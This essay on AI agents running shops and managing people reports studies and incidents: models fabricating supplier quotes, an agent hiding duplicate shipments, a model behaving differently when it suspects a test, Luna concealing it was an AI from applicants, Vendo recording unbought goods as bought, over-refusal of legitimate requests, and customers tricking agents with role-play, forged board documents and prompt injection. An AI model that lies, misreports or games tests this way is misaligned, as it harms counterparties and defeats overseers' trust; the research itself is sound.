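All three new models deceived suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. In another run, it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 per soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and GPT-6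 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for.

A made-up quote is a lie about a fact, not a bluff about one's own limit. There is a case for counting it as skill, because the agent's instructions say that only the bank balance matters, human negotiators bluff too, and inventing believable prices takes some understanding of the supplier. But in many legal systems, a supplier who agreed to a price because of such a lie can cancel the contract or sue for damages. He can also ask to see the invoice, stop delivering or warn other wholesalers.

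Suppose the kiosk owner's agent invents a rival quote and gets the price down from 90 cents to 88, which saves $800 a year. If the supplier finds out at once and cuts her off, she has to buy at 91 cents, which costs $400 a year more than the honest price. A week without stock while she switches costs about another $460. On those figures, the lie saves money on average if the chance of discovery is below about 48%. Adding a legal bill of $5,000 lowers that limit to about 12%. A simulation in which suppliers rarely check and never sue will therefore reward lies that a real owner couldn't afford, and overrate the agents that tell them.

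Lying doesn't seem to be necessary for a high score either. GPT-6 Astra never lied and made more than any of the four models in the table that did. In PieArena, the agent that lied more tended to get a larger share of the surplus, by 3.2 percentage points for each unit of difference in lie rates. The effect is small if a unit is the whole distance from never lying to always lying, which seems likely from the scales in the paper. The difference between Gemini 3 Pro's lie rate (about 40%) and Grok 4's (about 11%) would then be worth less than one percentage point.

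Lying was often more common when price was the only term. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23% in negotiations with several terms and 50% in those over price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over a single price relies on claims the other side can't check, such as costs or outside quotes. Buying canned drinks from a wholesaler is mostly haggling over price.

### The agent that suspected a test

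In November 2026 Andon Labs reported a different problem with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had just released. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 summarised the findings in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model suspected that it was in a test and recalled details of the paper about the benchmark. It took a supplier's closure for a trap and treated customer complaints as exam questions. It bargained weakly, placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and paid about 40% more for the same goods. The kiosk would lose more than $12,000 a year if it paid 40% more than 88 cents per can.

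Fable 5.2 finished 12th with $9,628, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484. Andon Labs attributes the poor result only partly to the model's reluctance to take risks. The model also had trouble keeping track of things. It still did much better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which finished with $5,422.

The model's suspicions were partly correct, since some suppliers do cheat and go bust, according to the benchmark's description. But a real wholesaler can go bust too, and a shop still has to order enough stock to sell. The final balance doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 bargained weakly because it thought the suppliers were fake or because it is timid with strangers who may be cheating. It might do better in a real shop in the first case, but would do just as badly in the second.

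Other evidence suggests that this kind of suspicion can change what a model does. In Anthropic's safety tests of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The LessWrong writer cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gives almost no indication of the effect's size or direction. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice added one line telling the model that its task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate at which it took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. This hints that awareness of a test makes the model more honest, but the experiment covered a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

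Simulated suppliers could give a misleading picture of how a model would bargain with real ones. The model may bargain more timidly or more honestly in a simulation, or it may lie more freely because it believes nobody will get hurt. The cleanest test would be to have the same model buy the same goods from simulated and real wholesalers, then compare the prices it paid and the claims it made to get those prices.

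## Resisting manipulation by customers and others

Some of a shop's losses are bad luck, such as a freezer that breaks down or a parcel that goes missing. A freezer is no more likely to break down in a week when the owner has let her insurance lapse, but an adversary, someone who gains when the shop loses, might wait for that week. He looks for whatever the owner has overlooked, tries again if he fails, and can tell other people what worked.

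### Why a 1% failure rate isn't safe

An agent that withstands 99 attempts out of 100 sounds fairly secure. But if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$ this comes to $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Making 300 attempts in person would take weeks, and the staff would soon recognise the man. Sending 300 messages to an agent might take an afternoon, or a few minutes if a program writes them.

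How much a business loses after one trick succeeds depends on whether the trick worked by chance or works every time. Suppose there are 100 possible tricks. Agent A has a 1% chance of being fooled on each attempt, whichever trick is used. Agent B always falls for one particular trick and never for the other 99. A test that tries every trick equally often gives both agents the same score, and someone who picks tricks at random has a 95% chance of fooling either agent within 300 attempts. Now suppose that person tells 300 people which trick worked, and each tries it once to get a $10 item for free. Agent A loses about $30, and Agent B loses $3,000.

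Real agents probably fall in between. Copies of one model can also run many shops, so a trick that works in one shop will often work in the others. Most tests report an average success rate, but a shop owner would learn more from how often the most effective known trick works.

### Project Vend, phase one

The best-documented case of people setting out to trick a shopkeeping agent is *Project Vend*, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, also played the wholesaler.

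The customers were Anthropic employees, and they immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for dangerous instructions, but it was much worse at refusing discounts. Customers talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and others then used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

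One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then ordered cubes too. The agent quoted prices without looking up the cost, then bought a large batch to sell for less than it had paid. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

The agent also lost money when nobody was manipulating it. It skipped its research on the cubes and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. For a time it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. On 1 April it claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer, and Anthropic never established why. Better tools and more careful instructions could plausibly fix many such errors. Giving in to customers is harder to fix, because Anthropic suspects it comes from training the model to be helpful.

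### Phase two and the supervising agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* update (December 2025) covers a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It had to research the price and delivery time before quoting either, and it still had to check with a human before buying anything. The business expanded to New York and London. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes the profit chart, which shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady weekly profits from October.

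Anthropic considers the forced research one of its most effective changes. It was less impressed by the supervisor, a second agent titled CEO that set sales targets and ruled on requests for leniency. After the supervisor was added, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But it approved about eight lenient requests for every one it denied. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop an item's full price, while a discount costs only part of it.

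The supervisor ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. If two agents each fall for 10% of tricks, only 1% get past both when their weaknesses are unrelated, but the same 10% get past both when their weaknesses are identical.

The profits also overstate how much harder the shopkeeper had become to manipulate, because customers had begun to tire of pressing it for deals. Those who persisted could still manipulate it. During a vote on the supervisor's name, one employee convinced the shopkeeper, with no evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted the same way. The shopkeeper eventually announced that a member of staff was now the actual CEO, and the experimenters had to take back control.

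Two other episodes involved the law. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The supervisor drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound before a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After an employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that employee as a guard. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the $10 an hour it offered was well below California's minimum wage. Both the request and the report could have come from honest people, so these episodes may not count as manipulation. But if an agent doesn't check whether a deal is legal, an adversary can easily cause trouble without lying to it.

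### The newspaper that got everything free

In mid-November 2025 Anthropic lent a similar machine to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025), which To Vima republished in full, describes what happened. The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7 and resisted manipulation while only a handful of people were in the chat. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced a temporary giveaway. A colleague then accused it of breaking an invented company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, all of which it gave away. By then the shop was more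 than $1,000 in the red. The newspaper later returned the PlayStation, and the article's headline puts the loss in the hundreds of dollars.

After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added the supervising agent. For a while the new version rejected price cuts and special requests. Then the reporter who had sent the 140 messages came back and used forged company documents to claim that the board had suspended the supervisor's powers and all sales for profit. The shopkeeper passed this on to the supervisor, which gave in after the two agents discussed it, and everything was free again.

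Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long chat history had crowded out the agent's original goals. The model also had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic sells, and few shops have 70 customers working together to cheat them. But these customers did it openly and for fun, while a real thief would have more to gain and good reason to keep a successful trick secret.

The supervisor failed because customers could influence it through the shopkeeper and could dispute its right to supervise. An approval step gives little protection if the person making a request can persuade the agent that the approver has been fired.

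### Sellers who manipulate buying agents

Sellers can also manipulate an agent that buys. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market in which agents acting for customers ordered meals or building work from agents acting for businesses. In their descriptions, some businesses invented awards and certificates, made up reviews, or spread fears about competitors. Others used prompt injection, hiding text in the description that looks like an instruction to the agent.

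The manipulation attempts had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, although the more aggressive kind of prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. According to Microsoft Research's summary of the study, *Magentic Marketplace*, three weaker models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b) sent all their payments to the manipulative business when it used prompt injection. Fake credentials and invented popularity were enough to attract extra payments from GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b.

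Sonnet 4.5 was also the model that accepted the forged board documents a few weeks later. Buying a meal is a different job from running a shop, and the newsroom version had fewer safeguards. The manipulative businesses in the simulation also used fixed texts, and Bansal and colleagues note that nobody in their market learned from earlier results. The journalists, by contrast, kept changing their approach until something worked. A test with a fixed set of tricks measures how an agent handles those tricks, so a high score is weak evidence that it would resist someone who can invent new ones.

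Sellers in the simulation could also profit without deception by replying first. When several businesses made offers, agents chose the first to arrive 60 to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Being first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as being last. Although Sonnet 4.5 resisted false claims, it was among the agents that most favored the first offer.

Some attacks that fool AI models would not fool a person. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers altered a picture of a candy watch so that an AI model would register it as an Apple Watch. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, recommended it as "more premium" than the competing watches. A business owner who leaves the shopping to an agent doesn't get the chance to spot the candy herself.

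Manic (2026) reports in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* that nine models made a total of 6,156 Christmas shopping trips, and Claude Opus never bought the obviously fake deal. That is a very good result, but a persistent attacker might still succeed. If the trips were divided equally among the models and every trip included the fake deal, Opus faced it 684 times. Zero failures in 684 trips is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to 0.44%. At that rate, an attacker who made 300 independent attempts would have a 73% chance of succeeding at least once.

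### Newer models and stranger tricks

Microsoft researchers next looked for tricks that people would be unlikely to think of. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) had a model turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about 30,000 bargaining tactics, many of them absurd. Buying agents tried these on agents selling coffee beans. Each bean was worth $4 to the seller, so accepting less meant selling at a loss. When GPT-5.1 played both sides without the tactics, it never sold at a loss in 1,000 negotiations. When buyers used the tactics, it did so in 0.5% of cases. The last column of the table applies the formula for repeated attempts to these results.

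| Selling agent | Negotiations in which it lost money | Chance of at least one loss in 300 independent attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.5% | 78% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% | Almost 100% |

The loss rates are averages over thousands of different tactics, so they don't show whether a tactic that worked once would work every time, which an adversary would most like to know. Huang and colleagues suspect that absurd tactics succeed because safety training concentrates on tricks that work on people. An agent with no learned response to a strange story tends to play along.

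Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and the older GPT-4.1. As buyers, the models did about as badly against manipulative sellers as against ordinary ones, but only because they already gave ordinary sellers nearly all the surplus. In a second task, arranging meetings, manipulation clearly worsened results for every model except Sonnet 4.6. Instructions to look out for the user's interests helped GPT-5.4 most and GPT-4.1 hardly at all.

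The most demanding test of recent models dates from November 2026. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) gave agents control of simulated payment, shopping and work apps, then had GPT-5.4 play scammers who could contact the agents only by message. Fraud specialists helped design the scams, which often began with a trivial request and built up to large ones. The table shows the share of Chinese-language scams that got money or sensitive information from some of the models tested.

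| Model | Scam alone | Scam with prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety instructions | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% |

GPT-6 did best of the uninstructed models against ordinary scams. But attackers can choose their method, so the higher figure in each row matters more, and Opus 4.6 did best on that measure. Language also affected the results. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from 18.1% to 43.1% in English, and the success rate of scams set in a workplace rose from 31.7% to 65.0%.

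GPT-5.4 achieved its low score partly by refusing legitimate requests too. It refused 45% of legitimate requests from real contacts, even when every available check confirmed them, and 55% when it was given the safety instructions. Most of the other models carried out legitimate requests without checking them, and would treat a fraudulent request the same way.

### Whether better agents will stay ahead

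How well an agent resists manipulation depends on how good it is compared with the people trying to cheat it. If both improve equally, the shop loses as much as before. Software bugs are different, because a bug that an agent can fix today won't get harder to fix when agents improve.

Attackers' tools are improving. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that scammers use AI to create fake shops, and that AI assistants then steer customers to them. Huang and colleagues' 30,000 tactics would have taken people years to write. Skilled people can still design more effective scams, though. In tests by He and colleagues, scams designed by people succeeded against Qwen3-8B 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best set designed by an AI model. The models were given only a topic and a difficulty level, so a criminal who gave a model more help could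 probably narrow the gap.

The same tools can also help defenders. He et al. trained Qwen3-8B against scams that an AI attacker invented and kept refining. The scams' success rate fell from 84.3% to 38.8%, and the trained model refused only 5% of legitimate requests. Training against a weaker attacker produced an agent that was easier to cheat, so better attack tools can produce better defenders if the defenders get to use them first.

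The relative-skill argument also has less force where an agent can check the facts. A customer may lie persuasively about a pan he bought last week, but the agent can look up the sale. In tests by He and colleagues, scams succeeded much more often when the agent had no way to check a claim. Yet even when they could check, the 11 models verified an average of only 14.5% of the claims they should have questioned, and none reached a third. Checking more often would help against both skilled and unskilled liars. An arms race would remain over claims that nobody can check, and over the records themselves, which an attacker can forge or have an accomplice confirm.

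### Rules, limits and approvals

Owners can use an AI agent even if people can sometimes fool it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the office experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year of its start. Much of the protection for such a business can sit outside the model, in software that a customer's arguments can't change.

*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested a selling agent against 50 difficult simulated buyers. Some begged or threatened, and others tried to get private data. On its own, the agent broke at least one rule in 88% of negotiations. When a separate program checked every action before it took effect, that figure fell to zero, and deals that kept to all the rules rose from 12% to 96%. In a related comparison, reminding the agent of the rules did not help.

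Versions of the program that only blocked forbidden actions reached a valid deal about 60% of the time, because many negotiations stalled. The full version raised this to 94% by replacing an unacceptable offer with the nearest acceptable one. For example, if the lowest price allowed was $90, it changed an offer of $85 to $90.

Buyers could exploit a fixed minimum price. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a buyer who worked out the minimum could keep offering exactly that amount, although they didn't test this. In their set-up, where the buyer could pay up to $120, such a buyer would take the whole $30 surplus without breaking a rule. They also found that the unchecked agent did slightly better in markets with thin margins, where a rigid rule leaves little room to bargain.

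A ban on selling below cost would have prevented both the losses on metal cubes and the newsroom's zero prices, but it would also stop a shop from clearing Christmas stock at a loss in January. A lenient agent also tends to give money away in other forms, as in Project Vend, where refunds and store credits replaced discounts. Each form needs its own rule, and each rule will sometimes block a sensible exception.

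Spending limits have a similar problem. The drinks kiosk that pays 88 cents a can makes a profit of $1,800 a year, or about $35 a week. But it has to spend about $677 a week on cans, so any workable limit lets the agent lose more than a third of the year's profit to one fake supplier. The owner could allow payments only to wholesalers she has approved, but then the agent couldn't switch to a cheaper one, or replace one that had gone out of business overnight, without her approval.

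Human approval works better when the approver can check the request independently of the agent. Reviewing thirty requests a week at four minutes each would take the owner two hours, and a customer who wants an answer at nine in the evening may have to wait until morning. If only refunds above $50 need approval, a cheat will ask for $49, possibly several times. The owner therefore has to limit the week's total as well as each refund, which means an honest customer has to wait for approval if a cheat has already used up the week's allowance.

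People who run shops also get cheated. He and colleagues cite the US Federal Trade Commission's figures for 2025, when Americans reported about $16 billion in fraud losses, including $3.5 billion to impostors. Anthropic notes that an AI manager only has to be competitive with a human one at a lower cost. That is the right standard, but none of these experiments tested a human shopkeeper the same way, so the size of the gap is unknown. Huang and colleagues assume that a human seller would have resisted the journalists' tricks. Most sellers probably would have, at least after giving away one PlayStation.

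Shops run by people limit their losses partly by being inflexible. They ask for receipts, refuse credit to strangers and make junior staff call the manager. An AI agent under the same restrictions would lose some of the advantage of settling any request at any hour, and it would sometimes have to refuse a refund to a customer who really had lost the receipt.

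## Managing workers and suppliers

Most of the people a shop depends on are honest, but they can still let it down. An assistant oversleeps, a painter has another job on Tuesday, or a potter who promised forty mugs has made only thirty. Coordination means getting people with their own knowledge, schedules and motives to do work that an AI agent can't do or check itself. The agent needs this ability more than a human owner does, because she can open the shop herself when nobody else turns up to do it.

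An agent that hands part of a programming job to another program can usually test the result by running it, but a manager who asks an assistant to open the shop at ten has to rely on the assistant's word, a camera, or a customer's complaint to learn whether it opened on time.

Coordination has six steps, and a written test can capture some part of each.

| Step | What a written test can score | What it misses |
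| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | Whether the agent reads applications sensibly and checks references | How the new worker turns out |
| Instructing | Whether the instructions are clear and complete | Whether anyone reads and follows them |
| Scheduling | Whether the rota covers every shift and is legal | Whether people turn up |
| Following up | Whether the agent chases a promise on a list | Whether it notices a problem that nobody listed |
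| Correcting | Whether its response fits a written record | Whether the worker's behaviour changes |
| Ending the relationship | Whether the decision fits the rules and the record | The conversation itself, and its effect on the other staff |

Scheduling is the part of this work most like a task-horizon task, because a program can check a rota. When one of the kitchenware shop's assistants calls in sick on Friday night, the owner can find out in a minute who is free on Saturday, but whether the other assistant agrees to come in depends partly on how the owner has treated her for the past year.

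Following up can matter a great deal. Suppose a shop can't open until a painter, an electrician and a sign-maker have all finished, and each has an 80% chance of finishing on time. The chance that all three finish on time is about 51%. If a reminder call a week earlier raises each one's chance to 95%, the chance that the shop opens on time rises to about 86%.

### How Luna hired its staff

The best-documented case of an agent managing people is Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and it runs the shop through email, a phone line and security cameras.

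The newsletter writer Clark Valberg reports that Luna had job adverts on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist within five minutes. It interviewed applicants by phone, made offers on the spot and hired two full-time workers. The technology news site TechStory reports that Luna turned down computer science and physics students who were curious about working for an AI, because they had no retail experience.

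The AI made some hiring mistakes that a person would probably have caught. The OECD incident record *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) describes an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan and attributes it to a system error.

daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna also chose not to tell applicants it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them. Valberg adds that a few applicants realised only when they noticed that its camera was off. To hire them, Luna withheld something they would want to know, much as agents in Vending-Bench lied to suppliers to get deals. But an employee finds out almost at once and can quit. A test that ended when the applicant accepted the job would miss this and count withholding the information as a success.

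### A painter, a rota and some suppliers

Luna commissioned a mural for the shop, and the painter finished it but resented the job. Claw Times, which draws on reports by Business Insider and NBC News, quotes the painter complaining that the company was putting people through AI experiments that served only itself. The mural counts as a completed task, but a shop that needs the same painter again next year may face a higher price or find the painter busy.

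The day after the grand opening, Luna got the rota wrong and had to email employees to ask whether anyone could come in. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also mentions scheduling mistakes, along with large orders that the shop didn't need. The scheduling mistakes are more surprising than the painter's resentment, because current models can easily work out a rota for two people. Presumably Luna could have done so too, but failed to check that the rota was in place.

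Later mistakes involved employment law and leave. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder, reports that Luna approved seven-day working weeks that may have broken California law. Luna and the agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm also approved all 26 leave requests they received. Each approval may have been reasonable by itself, but giving one employee leave can mean overworking another. If a shop opens every day with two staff on five-day weeks, and one is away for a week, the other has to work all seven days or the shop has to close for two. An agent that considers each request separately will miss this.

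*What happens when AI runs a store*, from the news site Sources, explains that Luna also had authority over supplier contracts. In its own account of the shop, *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote that it could handle logistics "at superhuman speed" but couldn't replicate the warmth its two employees gave the place. Speed helps with placing orders, but a supplier who delivers before being paid also has to trust the shop to pay.

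Luna made false statements, some of them about its own actions, according to the OECD record, which cites NBC News. Another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, made a similar error when about 25 Fortune journalists asked it to buy supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg reports that dozens of requests arrived at once, and Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them. A false record is worse than a missing one here, because an agent that reads "bought" has no reason to check again. Vendo then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said the agent does very well with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel.

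### The dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. As far as the company knew, this was the first time an AI boss had done so. 凤凰网's *全球首例* (2026), a Chinese report based on an article in Time, dates the decision to July.

Luna had written a staff handbook six days before hiring the worker. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook. TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded only 6 of the worker's 17 late arrivals and let the rest pass. On one shift, the worker was alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. The worker also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

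Andon Labs staff eventually stepped in and told Luna to make "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and then consider whether the employee was the right fit, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna found the handbook but proposed only a warning, which TechFeed describes as a verbal caution and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* calls a formal warning. A staff member then pointed out that formal talks with the worker had already failed. After reviewing the whole history, Luna recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. Andon Labs staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna had said the dismissal would be best done in a conversation, which meant a human had to do it.

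The accounts conflict on who gave the earlier warnings. Stan writes that Luna had spent months issuing progressive warnings and arranging extra training. 凤凰网 reports that Andon Labs staff had spoken to the worker in person and had to tell Luna about it. If 凤凰网 is right, people handled most of the correction as well as the dismissal.

Either way, "AI fires human" overstates Luna's role. Luna made a recommendation after two prompts, and asking whether somebody is "really the right fit" suggests the answer. Luna weighed a record that others had told it to assemble. Petersson said that a human manager would have dismissed the worker much earlier, and the handbook seems to support this. Someone who is late for 17 of 23 shifts will be late for the third time around the fourth shift, so a full-time worker would have been due a first written warning within about a week.

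Andon Labs then replayed the scenario three times with each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models did so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In a separate check, GPT-4o, an old model known for flattering its users, chose dismissal in 20% of runs. Three runs per model is very few, since a model that recommends dismissal 40% of the time would do so in all three runs in about 6% of cases. The replays also tested the easiest part of the job, which is deciding once the evidence has been gathered. The models mostly reached a defensible decision, but in the shop nobody had given Luna that evidence for weeks.

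The search for a replacement was, to my mind, the more worrying episode.

The applicant's file contained several warning signs, including frequent job changes, which Luna treated as evidence of broad experience. All seven models recommended hiring in all 21 replays. When Andon Labs reminded the models of the previous employee's behaviour, 18 of the 21 runs changed to checking references first. Luna couldn't reach any of the references, yet it gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. In replays of that stage, 17 of 21 runs did the same. The applicant was turned away only because Andon Labs insisted on at least one reference.

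Staff disagreed about what Luna was like as a boss. One employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried about the shop's failure to make money. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers found being managed by an AI "nauseating and disgusting".

### The shop's finances

Luna had forecast a profit within three months, which the founders told KTVU was unlikely. In the five months to mid-August, the shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186, or by about $7,800 a month. Some of that money went on setting up the shop, so the running losses were smaller. Petersson thought that lenient management and poor business judgement might both have contributed.

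A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from 2 December, shows the shop's tablet displaying "$26,247.21" without a label. If this is the bank balance, the shop has lost nearly $10,000 a month since mid-August and would run out of money in less than three months at that rate. But it could be something else, such as total sales.

Neither figure isolates the cost of bad coordination. Many new boutiques lose money in their first year, and nobody ran a second shop with a human manager for comparison. The staff also weren't under ordinary commercial pressure. In April the store lead, Felix Johnson, told Axios that they were not pushing sales, just seeing what went right and wrong (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

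The model may also have changed, since reports differ on which one Luna used. Stan says that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of the dismissal, while The Star and TechFeed say Claude Opus 4.8. The tablet in KQED's photograph shows the name Claude Fable 5.2. The shop's record therefore can't be used to score any one model.

### Memory, reluctance and legal standing

Three separate weaknesses contributed to Luna's failures, and a better model would help with them to different degrees.

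Memory is the most fixable problem. Luna lost the handbook and so had no rule to compare the late arrivals with. Andon Labs describes this as typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions but struggle to retain knowledge over long periods and to act without a prompt. A model that handles longer tasks should do better, but a simple program could already count late arrivals and send Luna the relevant page of the handbook after the third. It couldn't detect a kind of problem that nobody had thought to count.

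Luna was also reluctant to confront people, and memory doesn't fully explain this. It recorded six late arrivals, and under its own policy three within 30 days were enough for a formal written warning. Even when it had the handbook to consult, Luna first proposed a mild response. It had told staff not to worry too much about being late, and in its own account of the shop it wrote that it would work with an underperforming employee before considering dismissal. Yet it was willing to make stricter rules for everyone, which doesn't require telling a particular person that they have broken one. After a security camera showed an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, Luna tightened the handbook's rules on phones, Claw Times reports.

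The replays suggest that stronger models are less reluctant to dismiss workers, but they were no stricter about hiring. Greater strictness isn't always an improvement. An agent that dismissed everyone after a third late arrival would apply its policy consistently but soon have no staff. Petersson warns that companies increasingly train models to be ruthless in pursuing goals, and that people may not want to live with the managers that result. An employee who is late because her child is ill needs a different response from one who can't be bothered to get up, though both may send the same text message. A fair test would have to include both kinds of employee, just as a test of resisting manipulation has to include honest customers.

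An AI system isn't a legal person, so even a better model couldn't employ anyone or be bound by a lease. Andon Labs signed the lease and formally employs the workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. If Luna schedules an illegal seven-day week, Andon Labs is liable. A better model would avoid this mistake, but someone else would still be legally responsible for its decisions.

Courts and legislators are still working out who should be responsible when software is used to hire or fire people. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in the University of Miami's business law review, discusses Mobley v. Workday, in which a man over forty sued a provider of hiring software after more than a hundred rejections. The court let his claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, so companies that supply hiring software may face legal risk along with the employers that use it. The article also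 argues that when a machine dismisses someone, the law should focus on the need for human involvement. A 2025 California bill, the "No Robo Bosses" Act, would have required human oversight of promotion, discipline and dismissal (Fortune, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October.

An agent's lack of legal standing probably limits its usefulness less than the other two weaknesses do. A company can let an agent choose suppliers and draft contracts, then have a person sign them. Reviewing one dismissal in five months takes a few hours at most. Human approval takes much time only if the person has to redo the agent's work, as Andon Labs in effect did when it found the problem, prompted the review and supplied the missing history.

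### Simulated colleagues and customers

Testing an agent in a real shop is slow and expensive, and the agent's mistakes affect the staff. Some benchmarks therefore use language models to play the people it would deal with.

*TheAgentCompany*, which Xu, Song and colleagues published in 2024, simulates a small software company. It gives an agent 175 office tasks in areas such as programming, finance and personnel, and the agent must message simulated colleagues for some of the information it needs. The agent earns partial credit for reaching checkpoints. The best agent in the original results completed 24% of the tasks, and the best in a later version of the paper completed about 30%. These scores come from models of 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026.

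In one task, a simulated colleague told the agent whom to introduce itself to next, but the agent treated the job as finished without contacting that person. Another agent couldn't find the person it needed on the company's chat system, so it gave a different user that person's name. Both agents failed to follow up, and the second also left a false record, as Vendo did when it marked goods as bought when they hadn't been.

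*τ²-bench*, by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) at the customer-service company Sierra, tests an agent that helps customers of a shop, an airline or a phone company. In the phone-company tasks, only the simulated customer can operate the phone and see the result. The agent has to ask the customer to check a setting or restart the phone, then work out from the reply whether it helped. This is close to the definition of coordination. When Barres and colleagues let models operate the phone themselves, success rates were roughly 20 percentage points higher for the models they compared, so much of the difficulty lay in working through somebody else.

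That difficulty shrank quickly. The models in the original study solved at most about half of the phone-company tasks, but in November 2025 Anthropic reported about 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. This improvement, in under a year, is strong evidence that agents can learn to guide a cooperative person through a short technical job. But at 98% per conversation, an agent that handles 30 independent conversations a day for a busy shop would still get at least one wrong on about 45% of days.

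In one airline task, a benchmark that accepted only one answer failed a good solution. The rules banned changes to a customer's basic ticket, so the benchmark expected the agent to refuse. Opus 4.5 noticed that the rules allowed an upgrade to a better cabin, after which the customer could change the flight. A real airline might have praised the agent for helping the customer, or closed the loophole to protect its fares.

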